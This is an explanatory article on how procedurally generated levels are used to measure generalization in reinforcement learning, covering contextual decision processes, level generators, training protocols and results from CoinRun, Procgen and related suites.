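# Procedurally generated environments as tests of generalization in reinforcement learning

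## Level generators and the measurement of generalization

Procedurally generated environments are games and simulations in which a program called a generator, rather than a human designer, builds each level. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error, use these environments to test generalization by training a program on some levels and measuring how well it plays others. The generator turns a seed, a whole number that fixes all of its random choices, into a level with its own layout, objects, appearance and starting state. The same seed always produces the same level, so an experimenter can make thousands of levels with little effort, reserve some for testing, and tell other researchers exactly which ones were reserved. Video games used this technique, called procedural content generation, before reinforcement learning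 researchers did. NetHack, which dates from 1987, builds a new dungeon for every game.

At each step in these experiments, the learner, called an agent, receives an observation (such as a screen image or a grid of symbols), chooses an action and gets a numerical reward, which is very often zero. The agent chooses according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each available action given what the agent has observed. An episode is one run of play, from the starting state until the agent dies, finishes or runs out of time, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step so that the sum stays finite. Training adjusts the policy to increase its average return.

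### What a training score leaves open

For years the standard testbed was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games, and researchers tested agents on the same games used for training. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) points out that these games are nearly deterministic, so an agent can more or less memorize a sequence of actions. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli et al., 2020) observes that Go-Explore, then the best method on the notoriously hard Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, worked by memorizing action sequences that led back to places it had already reached. On a fixed level, a policy that recognizes ladders and enemies wherever they appear can earn the same return as one that has stored a string of button presses, so further testing on that level cannot distinguish them.

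Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, showed how large the gap between training and test performance can be. Their suite, Procgen, consists of 16 arcade-style games and normally generates a new level for every episode. For this experiment they instead trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, roughly as in an Atari game. The agent began on the first level, moved to the next when it succeeded, and ended the episode when it failed. In most of the games the agents became competent on the first several levels, though they rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers then put the levels in random order, performance fell so far that they concluded the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general. They describe the training curves as "an illusion of meaningful progress". The set-up is extreme, since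 the agents saw so few levels, but the drop could not have been predicted from the training scores.

### Levels as contexts

Researchers define "other levels" precisely using the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a single task with a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) added a hidden quantity, called the context, that stays constant while the agent acts. In the paper's example, a website visitor's age, location and device affect how that person responds to the site. They do not change during the visit, and the site has to infer them from the visitor's behavior.

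*Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017) has the most compact definition, a tuple $(C, S, A, \mathcal{M})$ in which $C$ is the set of contexts and $\mathcal{M}$ maps each context $c$ to the remaining parts of a decision process:

$$\mathcal{M}(c) = \{p^c,\; r^c,\; \mu^c\}$$

These are the transition probabilities, the rewards and the starting-state distribution under context $c$. All contexts share the same states and actions, but everything else may differ. A single policy must work across all contexts.

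*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes the context in the state, and most later work on generated levels follows it. A full state is a pair $(s, c)$, and the transition function gives probability zero to any step that changes $c$. The survey also adds a distribution $p(c)$ over contexts and lets the context alter what the agent observes as well as what happens. In Procgen, each game is one contextual process and the context is the level seed. The agent sees only the screen, never the seed. Other environments reveal the context, which makes the problem easier because the agent need not infer which version of the task it faces.

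Kirk and colleagues leave some random events out of the context, such as whether an attack in NetHack hits or misses. Treating these outcomes as a further hidden seed would in principle make the game deterministic, but they argue that nobody can control such events outside a simulator. Two plays of the same level may therefore go differently, and the return measured on one level is itself an average over plays.

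The framework is still in use. *Before We Adapt* (2026), a study of agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings, uses it to describe its tests and separates physical context from behavioral context.

### Zero-shot generalization and the generalization gap

An experiment now needs two sets of contexts, $C_{train}$ and $C_{test}$, both subsets of $C$. Write $\mathcal{M}|_{C'}$ for the process restricted to the contexts in $C'$, with the probabilities rescaled to sum to one. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is its return averaged over contexts:

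$$\mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_c$ is the single level that context $c$ specifies. The agent may interact with the training levels for a fixed number of steps, after which the experimenter measures its zero-shot generalization, $\mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{test}})$. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no training on the test levels. It may still adapt within an episode. For example, a policy with memory can detect that the floor is slippery and walk more carefully.

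Call this number $R_{\text{test}}(\pi)$ for short, and let $R_{\text{train}}(\pi)$ be the same average taken over the training levels. The generalization gap is the difference between them:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = R_{\text{train}}(\pi) - R_{\text{test}}(\pi)$$

A large positive gap indicates memorization, but a small gap is harder to interpret. A random policy has a gap of about zero because it does equally badly on all levels, and Cobbe and colleagues report that in some of their games the gap was small only because the agents did poorly on both sets of levels. For this reason, Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, recommends reporting every gap alongside the return of a random policy on the same levels. The gap is also uninformative if the test levels happen to be easier than the training levels, because the easier test can offset a real failure to generalize.

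Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend the return on test levels as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. They give one argument for the gap. If algorithm A has a higher test return but a much larger gap than algorithm B, someone about to use one of them in a new setting might prefer B, because its performance after deployment should stay closer to what its developers saw in training. That is reasonable if the size of the gap carries over from the benchmark to the new setting. The definition of the gap does not guarantee this, and they stress in the same survey how much these algorithms' performance varies from task to task.

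### Generators with and without controls

Every generator computes a level from some input, but suites differ in how much of that input the experimenter can control. In Procgen, the experimenter picks a seed, and the code uses it to determine the layout, the artwork, and where and when enemies appear. The experimenter can't add an enemy and keep the rest of the level the same without rewriting the generator, and consecutive seeds produce levels that are no more alike than those from any other two seeds.

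Other generators let the experimenter set parameters directly. In the Distracting Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks with visual disturbances, parameters determine the colors of objects and the position of the camera. Kirk and colleagues call such environments controllable and reserve "procedural content generation" for environments controlled only by a random seed, though the term usually covers both. They also sort parameters by type: continuous values, such as a coefficient of friction; ordered whole numbers, such as the number of monsters; and unordered options, such as a choice of color schemes. Only the first two types have a range, so only they allow tests outside the range used in training.

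Several suites combine the two designs. *MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) introduces MiniHack, a suite built from parts of NetHack. The researcher describes a level in a small language and can leave any part of it open. One sample script lays two rivers across a ten-by-ten grid, picks water, lava or ice for them at random, adds two random monsters, and turns five percent of the floor into trees. Another specifies every wall of a map and puts a bat at one exact position. Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional climbing game, generates its floor plans from a seed but lets the experimenter set the visual features and, to some extent, the complexity of the layout.

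DeepMind's XLand has the most elaborate division of tasks into parts. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a combination of a world (terrain, objects and starting positions), a game (a goal for each player) and the policies of the other players. Goals are logical combinations of simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere". The same terrain can therefore be used for an object search or a game of hide and seek. The controls and the way players perceive the world stay constant.

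A test can measure generalization only across the features that its environments vary. Kirk and colleagues counted 55 environments in which researchers could test zero-shot generalization. The starting state, which includes the layout, varies in 42 of them, and the appearance varies in 29. Only 20 vary the reward, and only 19 vary the dynamics, the rules by which actions change the world. Kirk and colleagues attribute this difference to engineering, because moving or redrawing objects takes less work than writing a simulator with adjustable physics.

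### Three protocols for seed-only environments

If the generator accepts only a seed, the experimenter's only real decision is how many levels to train on. The test set is the generator's full distribution or a random sample from it. Kirk and colleagues distinguish three protocols by the number of training levels.

The harshest test of generalization is to train an agent on a single level and test it on everything the generator can produce. "A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning" found no benchmark that does this among those where a random seed is the only control over the levels, and suggests that the difficulty deters researchers. An agent that has seen only one NetHack dungeon will meet monsters and objects in the next that its training did not prepare it for.

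In the limited-level protocol, the agent trains on a fixed set of levels small enough that it could do well by memorizing them and then fail on the rest. Procgen's generalization test works this way, with 200 training levels in the easy setting and 500 in the hard one. The tests in Rogue-Gym, a simplified dungeon game, and MarsExplorer, a grid world about mapping unknown terrain, use the same protocol, as do some studies that use JumpingFromPixels, a small jumping game.

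In the full-distribution protocol, the agent instead trains on all levels except those from some seeds that the experimenter holds out for the test. The survey lists MiniGrid (a family of simple grid worlds), the NetHack Learning Environment, MiniHack and Alchemy (a three-dimensional game about potions) as benchmarks that use this protocol. An agent can hardly memorize so many training levels, so the test rules out memorization but, according to the survey, little else. It leaves open whether a new seed from a familiar generator is new in any deeper sense. Kirk and colleagues still want this protocol to become the minimum standard in all of reinforcement learning, because the older custom of testing on the training environment rules out even less.

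These labels describe how the suites are usually used more than fixed properties of the software, and the suites' own papers depart from them. Cobbe and colleagues train and test on the full distribution of Procgen levels to measure how fast an agent learns. Küttler and colleagues ask for an average over 1,000 episodes on unseen seeds and place no restriction on training, but they also ran an experiment with limited sets of seeds. Samvelyan and colleagues recommend training on a limited number of seeds to evaluate generalization in MiniHack, but they train their own baseline agents on the full distribution. A claim that an agent "generalizes on MiniHack" is therefore incomplete without the number of levels it trained on.

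Crafter, Hafner's two-dimensional survival game, fits none of the three. Every episode takes place in a new world, so memorizing a map does not help the agent. There is no separate test set, and the score summarizes what the agent achieved over all its training episodes. The score therefore combines how well the agent plays in unfamiliar worlds with how quickly it learned to play.

### Interpolation, recombination and extrapolation

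Control over the parameters allows finer distinctions, which Kirk and colleagues illustrate with a simulated world with adjustable friction $f$ and gravity $g$. In each training level, one quantity takes a value from 0.5 to 1 while the other stays at 1. On a chart with friction on one axis and gravity on the other, these levels form two line segments that meet at (1, 1). The agent experiences low friction and low gravity during training, but never both together.

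A test at $f = 0.5, g = 1$ is interpolation, because that point lies on one of the segments. A test at $f = 0.5, g = 0.5$ or at $f = 0.5, g = 0.9$ is combinatorial interpolation, because each value occurred in training but not in that combination. A test at $f = 0.2, g = 0.5$ is extrapolation, because friction is outside its training range. A test at $f = 1.1, g = 1.5$ is also extrapolation, with both quantities outside their training ranges.

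The survey's formal definition of combinatorial interpolation does not quite match its own examples. It defines the term as testing inside the convex hull of the training set, the smallest shape without dents that contains every training point. For the two segments, that shape is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5), where $f + g$ is always at least 1.5. The survey's two examples add up to 1.0 and 1.4, so both fall outside. They do fit the survey's looser definition, values seen separately but not in combination, which covers the whole square from 0.5 to 1 on each axis. A benchmark that groups points such as (0.8, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5) under one name may average an easier test with a harder one. The first point lies between training points in the ordinary geometric sense, while the second requires the agent to combine two extremes.

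The shape of the training set matters as well as its size. If friction and gravity had varied independently, the training levels would have filled the square, leaving no unseen combinations to test. If they had varied together slightly, in a band around each segment, the agent would have had some evidence that both can change at once. With bare segments it has none, so Kirk and colleagues expect every form of generalization to be harder. They also propose a rough order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest: interpolation along an ordered quantity, new combinations that involve an unordered choice such as a color scheme, extrapolation along an ordered quantity, and options from an unordered list that the agent has never seen. They see no reason to expect standard methods to succeed at extrapolation without some prior knowledge or adaptation during the test.

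None of these tests can be run on levels specified only by a seed, because seeds have no axes along which to interpolate. *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL* (2026) gives this as its reason for using CARL, a collection of environments with user-set features, instead of Procgen. The table compares the main suites on this point.

| Suite | Kind of world | What varies between levels | Who controls it |
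|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen | 16 two-dimensional arcade-style games | Layout, artwork, position and timing of enemies and objects | The seed; the experimenter chooses only easy or hard |
| NetHack Learning Environment | The complete dungeon game, as a grid of symbols | Dungeon structure, monsters, items, the hero's role and equipment | The seed; the experimenter can fix the hero |
| MiniHack | Rooms, mazes and puzzles made from NetHack parts | Whatever the level description leaves open | The experimenter writes the description; the seed fills in the rest |
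| Crafter | Two-dimensional survival game | Terrain, resources, creatures | The seed |
| MiniGrid | Small grid worlds | Starting state, including layout | The seed |
| BabyAI | Grid world with written instructions | Starting state and goal | The seed, with some settings open to the experimenter |
| Obstacle Tower | Three-dimensional tower of rooms | Floor plans and visual features | The seed for floor plans; the experimenter for visual features |
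| CARL | Collection of environments of several kinds | Depending on the environment: dynamics, appearance, reward, starting state | The experimenter |
| XLand | Three-dimensional physical world with up to three players | Terrain, objects, goals, behavior of other players | Generated, with many parameters open to the experimenter |

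## How levels are generated and how varied they are

A generator's algorithm determines which levels can occur and how often each one does. Two generators may both accept billions of seeds, but one may produce billions of different levels and the other only a few dozen. The algorithm therefore affects what a test on held-out seeds measures.

### Placing, dividing and digging

Many generators place objects at random but rule out placements that would spoil the level. According to Cobbe and colleagues, Procgen games generally choose an object's position with equal probability from the valid locations, and some games add further constraints. In Miner, a digging game, no object may start next to the player. In Chaser, which resembles *Ms. Pac-Man*, the three large stars must lie in different quarters of the map. MiniHack also places an object at random when the level description doesn't specify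 its position.

Shaker, Liapis and colleagues, in *Constructive generation methods for dungeons and levels*, describe two ways to generate a dungeon's rooms and corridors. One, binary space partitioning, cuts a rectangle in two along a random line and keeps cutting the pieces until they are too small to divide. It puts one room of random size in each piece, then draws corridors in the reverse order of the cuts, joining the two sides of each cut. The rooms cannot overlap because each stays inside its own piece, and the corridors connect every room to the rest.

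The other method sends a simulated digger through solid rock. At the first step, the digger has a 5 percent chance of turning and a 5 percent chance of adding a room, and each chance rises by five percentage points for every tile it digs without that event. The digger cannot see the whole map, and in the chapter's short sample run it produces two overlapping rooms and a dead-end corridor.

Shaker and colleagues call both methods constructive, meaning that they run in a fixed, usually short time and never evaluate a level to decide whether to replace it. Any guarantee about the finished level must therefore come from the construction steps.

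### Mazes

Procgen uses Kruskal's algorithm in Maze, Heist and Chaser. The algorithm starts with a grid of cells that are all walled off from one another and considers the walls in random order. It removes a wall only if no path yet connects the cells on either side. This guarantees that exactly one path joins any two cells when the algorithm finishes. Prim's algorithm gives the same guarantee but grows the maze outward from a single cell.

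Designers often modify the result. Chaser removes further walls until no dead ends remain, because a player chased into one would die. The number of possible mazes of this kind also grows quickly with size, from only 192 on a grid of three by three cells to more than 500 million on a grid of five by five.

### A cave in two updates

Cellular automata produce more irregular layouts. A cellular automaton is a grid in which every cell repeatedly updates its state based on the states of its neighbors. Procgen uses one to generate the caves of CaveFlyer and the open levels of Jumper, citing Johnson, Yannakakis and Togelius's *Cellular automata for real-time generation of infinite cave levels*. Their method turns half the cells of a 50 by 50 grid into rock at random. It then updates all cells at once, making a cell rock if at least five of its eight neighbors are rock, and floor otherwise.

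Of the 48 cells in the grid below, 24 start as rock (X) and 24 as floor (.). Everything outside the grid counts as rock.

```
Start              After one update   After two updates

. X X X . X . X    X X X X X . X X    X X X X X X X X
X . . X X . . .    X . X X X . . X    X X X X X . . X
. X . X X . . X    X . . X X . . .    . . . X X . . X
X . X . X X . .    . . . X X . . X    X . . X X . . .
. . . X X . . X    X . . X X X . .    X . X X X . . X
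X . X X X . X .    X X X X X X . X    X X X X X X X X
```

The rock in the third row and second column has only three rock neighbors at the start, so it becomes floor in the first update. The floor cell in the fourth row and fourth column has six, so it becomes rock. In the second update, the floor cell in the second row and second column also becomes rock, because six of its neighbors are now rock. The scattered noise is now two smooth-sided caves, with six floor cells in the left one and nine in the right.

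If the generator now puts the player in one cave and the goal in the other, nobody can finish the level. More updates will never open the wall between the caves, because each cell in it has at least five rock neighbors, two in its own column and three in the column beside it. Johnson and colleagues met the same problem where one 50 by 50 grid borders another. If no passage crosses the border, their program picks the two floor cells closest to it, digs a tunnel between them, and runs two more updates to smooth the result.

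### Noise, tiles and search

Outdoor terrain usually comes from noise functions, which assign a height to every point so that nearby points have similar heights. Midpoint displacement, one of the simplest, starts with a line whose ends have heights of, say, 10 and 20. It gives the midpoint their average, 15, plus a random offset of up to 8 in either direction. It then repeats this on each half with offsets of up to 4, then 2, and so on, which produces large hills with small bumps on them. Height cutoffs determine which points become water, grass or mountain. Crafter generates its landscapes with a related noise function. Johnson and colleagues object that many such methods, like Procgen's games, offer no control beyond the seed, so a designer cannot slightly increase the amount of water.

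Wave function collapse builds a map from a set of tiles and a list of which tiles may touch. At first, every position could hold any tile. The algorithm finds a position with few remaining options, picks one of those tiles at random, and rules out tiles that no longer fit nearby, which may rule out others farther away. It repeats this until every position has one tile, and starts again or backtracks if a position has no options left. Because the rules cover only neighboring tiles, they do not prevent sealed-off areas. *Beyond Specialization* (Jestel, Bach and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot navigation, therefore uses only the largest connected region of each map.

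Search-based generators evaluate many candidate levels and keep the better ones. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier work that used a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidates, to find maps with long paths from start to finish. The same search can operate on generators instead of levels. The dissertation *Using genetic algorithms to find cellular automata rule sets* looked for update rules that produce maze-like layouts. Earle, Snider and colleagues (2021) used neural networks as the update rules in *Illuminating Diverse Neural Cellular Automata for Level Generation*. Their quality-diversity search keeps the best candidate of each type rather than only the single best overall, so it produces a varied collection of generators.

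Search gives designers control that random placement lacks, but it takes more computing time. It also makes the distribution of levels depend on the criteria used in the search. An agent tested on maps selected for long paths faces a different distribution from one tested on the unfiltered output of the same rules, even if the two sets look alike.

### Why solvability is hard to guarantee

A plain maze can be solved if a path connects the player to the goal. A program can check this with a flood fill, which marks every cell reachable from the player's position. A connected map is not enough in games with jumping, falling rocks or moving enemies, because the player must also be able to make each jump and survive the rocks and enemies.

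Procgen's generators contain rules meant to prevent known kinds of impossible level. Climber adds platforms one after another so that each is reachable, and leaves out any enemy that would make the level unsolvable. Jumper roughens long vertical walls to give the player footholds, and never places two obstacles side by side. Heist must place its colored locks and keys so that the player can open the locks in some order. Cobbe and colleagues describe these precautions but no solver that checks the finished levels. They write that solvability "is not strictly guaranteed", but that in each game more than 99 percent of levels "are believed to be solvable".

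A few impossible levels are acceptable for most purposes. If one level in a hundred were impossible, a perfect agent would still finish 99 percent of the levels, and the loss would affect every algorithm equally. Impossible levels matter more to researchers who study individual failures or want to know whether an agent has reached the maximum score.

### Counting levels instead of seeds

Suppose a gridworld has an interior of 4 by 4 cells, the goal is always in the same corner, and the seed determines only the agent's starting cell and the direction it faces. The agent can start in any of the 15 other cells and face any of four directions, so the generator has $15 \times 4 = 60$ distinct levels, however many seeds it accepts.

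Suppose that a researcher trains on 200 random seeds and tests on others. If all $N$ levels are equally likely, the expected share of them that appears among $n$ training seeds is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^n$$

With $N = 60$ and $n = 200$, the training set should contain about 96.5 percent of the levels, or 58 of the 60, so each "held-out" seed has a 96.5 percent chance of producing a level from the training set. An agent that had memorized its training levels, earning a return of 1 on each and 0 on all others, would average about 0.965 on the test. The generalization gap would be 0.035, and the agent would seem to generalize almost perfectly.

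By the same formula, a generator needs about 20,000 equally likely levels for only one percent of test seeds to repeat one of 200 training levels. Generators often favor some levels over others, which makes repeats more common. An experimenter who can read the full starting state of each level can compare these states and drop any test level that also occurs in training.

Duplicates are only the most obvious lack of variety. A Procgen maze against a new background passes the comparison as a new level, although the route to the cheese is the same. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, meet a similar difficulty with a generator of research problems for AI systems. Because explicit settings rather than seeds define each problem, they can count the possibilities. A research area with $m$ replaceable program parts, $d$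 datasets and $b$ software variants yields

$$6b\,(2^m - 1)\,(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1)$$

problems. The factor 6 comes from three ways of scoring and two kinds of starting code. At least one part must be open to change, and each dataset serves for development, for testing or not at all, with at least one in each of the first two roles. Two parts, two datasets and one variant already give 36 problems, and the whole generator supports billions. Many of those differ in a single dataset or setting, so the total is an upper limit on variety.

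### Training on one generator and testing on another

Jestel and colleagues tested how much the generator's algorithm matters by training policies to steer a simulated wheeled robot through maps from four generators. The robot receives laser distance readings and the direction and distance to its goal. The first generator scatters obstacles sparsely over open ground. The second makes mazes with Prim's algorithm and removes some walls, and the third cuts corridors along a random network. The fourth uses wave function collapse to produce warehouses, caverns and other tiled layouts. All four guarantee a passable route.

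Four policies trained on maps from one generator each, and a fifth trained on maps from all four in equal shares. Every policy trained for 100 million steps, with new maps every million steps. The researchers repeated each training run with three random seeds. They then tested every policy on 1,000 maps from each generator. The table gives the percentage of maps on which the robot reached its goal.

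| Trained on | Sparse | Maze | Graph | Wave function collapse | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Graph | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Wave function collapse | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

The sparse-trained policy succeeds on 99.5 percent of unseen maps from its own generator, but in mazes it drives straight toward the goal and hits a wall 96.7 percent of the time. Testing only on new seeds from the same generator would miss this failure. The maze-trained policy transfers far better, succeeding on 84.6 percent of sparse maps. However, it has learned a speed that suits corridors, and in the open it sometimes overshoots the goal and circles it until time runs out.

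Jestel and colleagues conclude that diversity of generators during training is the most important factor for generalization, but their results show only that training on several generators barely reduces performance on any one of them. The policy trained on all four generators nearly matches or slightly beats each specialist on the specialist's own maps, with no more training steps. But it had trained on every kind of map in the test. The study did not train a policy on three generators and test it on the fourth, which would show whether diversity helps on an unfamiliar kind of map. The best evidence on that point is the wave function collapse specialist, whose varied training maps gave it the highest average of the four specialists.

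A low score in the table can reflect the difficulty of the maps rather than the policy's unfamiliarity with them. Even the policy trained on mazes fails in them a quarter of the time. In a second experiment, the researchers trained on all four generators and added directions from a route planner to the robot's inputs. Success in mazes rose from 70.3 to 98.8 percent, so most of the remaining maze failures came from the need to plan a route, which more varied maps had not taught the policy to do.

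### When training changes the distribution

In the setups described so far, the generator alone determines how often each level appears. Some training methods adjust this as the agent learns, and *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) examines two of them. One of these, Prioritized Level Replay, leaves the generator unchanged. For each level the agent has seen, it stores an estimate of how much the agent could still learn there, typically based on the error in the agent's prediction of its return. At each new episode, the method either draws an unseen level or replays an old one, favoring old levels with high estimates and those it hasn't replayed recently.

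The preference can be extreme. Prioritized Level Replay ranks the levels and, in Jiang's Procgen setting, weights each by one over its rank to the tenth power, so the second level gets less than a thousandth of the weight of the first. The agent does not stay on one level, because the rankings change after every replay and thirty percent of replays follow a separate rule that favors the levels left unplayed for longest. Even so, an agent trained on 200 seeds does not play all 200 levels equally often.

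PAIRED trains the level generator as well as two agents. It rewards the generator for levels on which one agent, the antagonist, does much better than the other, the protagonist. The generator gets no reward for an impossible level, because both agents fail. But Jiang found that on a car-racing task the generator often exploited incidental differences between the agents and produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

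Under either method, an agent may train on one distribution of levels and be tested on another, even when the same program generates both sets. The mismatch does the most harm when the agent cannot observe what has changed. Suppose one track in ten is icy, the ice is invisible, and the method picks icy tracks half the time because they are hard. The agent will learn to drive as if half of all tracks were icy, which is too cautious when only a tenth are. Jiang calls this curriculum-induced covariate shift and proposes a correction that restores the original probabilities of such hidden features.

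### Games written by language models

All these generators vary the levels of a game that a person wrote. Two projects from 2026 use language models to write the game as well.

In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that compares AI models with human players. They began with 7,500 titles from Apple's App Store and Steam, and kept popular, highly rated games that have a measurable score and that someone can play within minutes. A language model wrote a new JavaScript version of each of the 100 remaining games from a description. A model then wrote test scripts that simulated play, and fixed bugs until the game passed. Finally, a person played the game and asked for changes, in 4.7 rounds on average. The whole process took about half an hour per game.

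The evidence that the games vary comes from human judgment. Participants compared clips of the new games with clips of the originals and of unrelated games, and rated the similarity of the mechanics at 85.6 out of 100 for the true source and 16.8 for unrelated games. The new versions therefore preserve much of the variety among the originals. Three annotators also rated how much each game demands of seven abilities, including memory, planning and physical reasoning, and found a wide spread. Both measures compare one game with another and don't show how much the levels within a game differ, which a test on held-out levels depends on.

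*PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) makes such games fast enough for reinforcement learning. It gives a language model a short description and a fixed set of instructions, and the model returns one JavaScript file with a function that resets the game from a seed. *PlayTrain* made versions of eight Atari games and all 16 Procgen games this way. An automatic check confirms that the file works with standard training software and produces proper images. It then plays the same random actions in two copies of the game and requires identical images. This shows that levels are reproducible but not that they vary, because a game that ignored its seed and always built the same level would also pass. The check does not test whether the levels can be finished, although 20 people played eight of the games.

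Truong and colleagues show variety mainly through examples. A request in plain English can change a game's parameters (a version of *Breakout* with three balls and smaller bricks), its structure (a *Q\*bert* map larger than the screen) or its appearance (the arctic game *Frostbite* moved to a jungle). For ordinary levels, every training episode uses a new seed, and the final test uses eight held-out ones. With only eight levels, the average score has a standard error about eleven times that of a 1,000-map test, if difficulty varies equally in both. They acknowledge that people still need to play a new environment to evaluate it definitively.

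## Experiments that vary the number of training levels

One way to measure memorization is to train the same kind of agent on increasingly large sets of levels while keeping the amount of training fixed. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) did this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a platform game they built for the purpose and first released in 2018. A year later, mostly the same team at OpenAI extended the experiment to the 16 games of Procgen. The scores are now dated because they come from the algorithms and networks of that time, but researchers still use the protocols.

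### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the character starts at the far left of the level and a single coin lies at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The only reward comes from collecting the coin, and the episode ends when the character collects it, when the character dies or after 1,000 steps. For each level, the generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the level's length and how often obstacles appear.

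Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on eight fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on one unbounded set in which every episode used a new random seed. Each agent trained for 256 million steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. The researchers averaged each final agent's results over 10,000 episodes on training levels and 10,000 on unseen ones. They repeated the experiment five times, with new training sets each time.

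They also compared two neural networks for processing the screen image, Nature-CNN (a three-layer network from earlier work on Atari games) and the deeper IMPALA-CNN. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, unseen | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
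| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN both solve nearly every training level but only two thirds of unseen ones. Cobbe and colleagues write that Nature-CNN overfits substantially below 4,000 levels and still noticeably at 16,000. This slightly understates the overfitting, because Nature-CNN's gap between training and unseen levels is still 12 points at 4,000 levels. IMPALA-CNN's gap is 2 points at 4,000 levels and below 1 point at 8,000. The number of levels needed to close the gap therefore depends on the agent as well as the game.

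In the unbounded run, Nature-CNN scored 0.8 points higher in the training column, even though the agent had not practiced on any of the levels in either column. A gap of about a point is therefore too small to be evidence of memorization.

According to OpenAI's *The generalization challenge*, an episode lasts about 100 steps on average, so each agent played roughly 2.6 million episodes. That comes to about 25,600 plays of each level in the smallest set and 160 in the largest fixed set. OpenAI's estimate of "thousands to millions" is too high. Because agents trained on fewer levels also repeated each level more often, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of levels from the effect of repetition.

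Varying the number of training levels isolates memorization of particular levels. Training and unseen levels come from the same generator and differ systematically only in whether the agent has practiced on them, so a large performance gap must come from something the agent learned about individual levels. But the experiment cannot show which feature of the levels a successful agent relies on. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that runs right and ignores the coin earns the same return as one that looks for it. This is true on both training and unseen levels, even with an unlimited training set. Researchers could tell the two agents apart only when they later moved the coin.

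Cobbe and colleagues preferred to compare agents using a fixed set of 500 levels. They also considered comparing how fast agents learn on the unbounded set, where every new level tests generalization, but settings that speed up training don't necessarily improve generalization. Several techniques from image recognition, including penalizing large network weights and randomly masking parts of the image, raised the score on unseen levels. Making the agent's actions more random helped most, but those agents trained for 512 million steps, twice as many as the agents with the weight penalty.

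The same team also tested RandomMazes, in which the agent sees only the 9 by 9 patch of cells around it. The gap was still 12 points at 16,000 training levels and fell below 1 point only at 64,000. The number of levels needed may therefore differ greatly between games.

### Procgen's games and protocols

Because CoinRun might not be representative of other games, Cobbe and colleagues built Procgen, a set of 16 games. It includes a significantly harder version of CoinRun that no longer displays the character's velocity on the screen. In every game, the agent sees a 64 by 64 color image and chooses from the same 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games, so one training program can run all of them. The table describes the games and gives the easy-mode constants that researchers use to put scores on a common scale.

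| Game | The player's task | $R_{min}$ | $R_{max}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Run and jump to the coin | 5 | 10 |
| StarPilot | Fly sideways, shooting enemies and dodging their fire | 2.5 | 64 |
| CaveFlyer | Steer a ship through caves to a friendly ship | 3.5 | 12 |
| Dodgeball | Hit every enemy with a ball, then reach a platform | 1.5 | 19 |
| FruitBot | Pass through gaps in walls, collecting only fruit | −1.5 | 32.4 |
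| Chaser | Collect all the orbs in a maze while enemies give chase | 0.5 | 13 |
| Miner | Dig for diamonds under falling boulders, then leave | 1.5 | 13 |
| Jumper | Find a carrot with the help of a compass | 3 | 10 |
| Leaper | Cross lanes of traffic and a river of floating logs | 3 | 10 |
| Maze | Find the cheese | 5 | 10 |
| BigFish | Eat smaller fish and avoid larger ones | 1 | 40 |
| Heist | Use colored keys to reach a locked-up gem | 3.5 | 10 |
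| Climber | Climb platforms and collect stars | 2 | 12.6 |
| Plunder | Sink enemy ships and spare friendly ones | 4.5 | 30 |
| Ninja | Jump across ledges, past bombs, to a mushroom | 3.5 | 10 |
| BossFight | Dodge a large ship's attacks and hit it when its shields drop | 0.5 | 13 |

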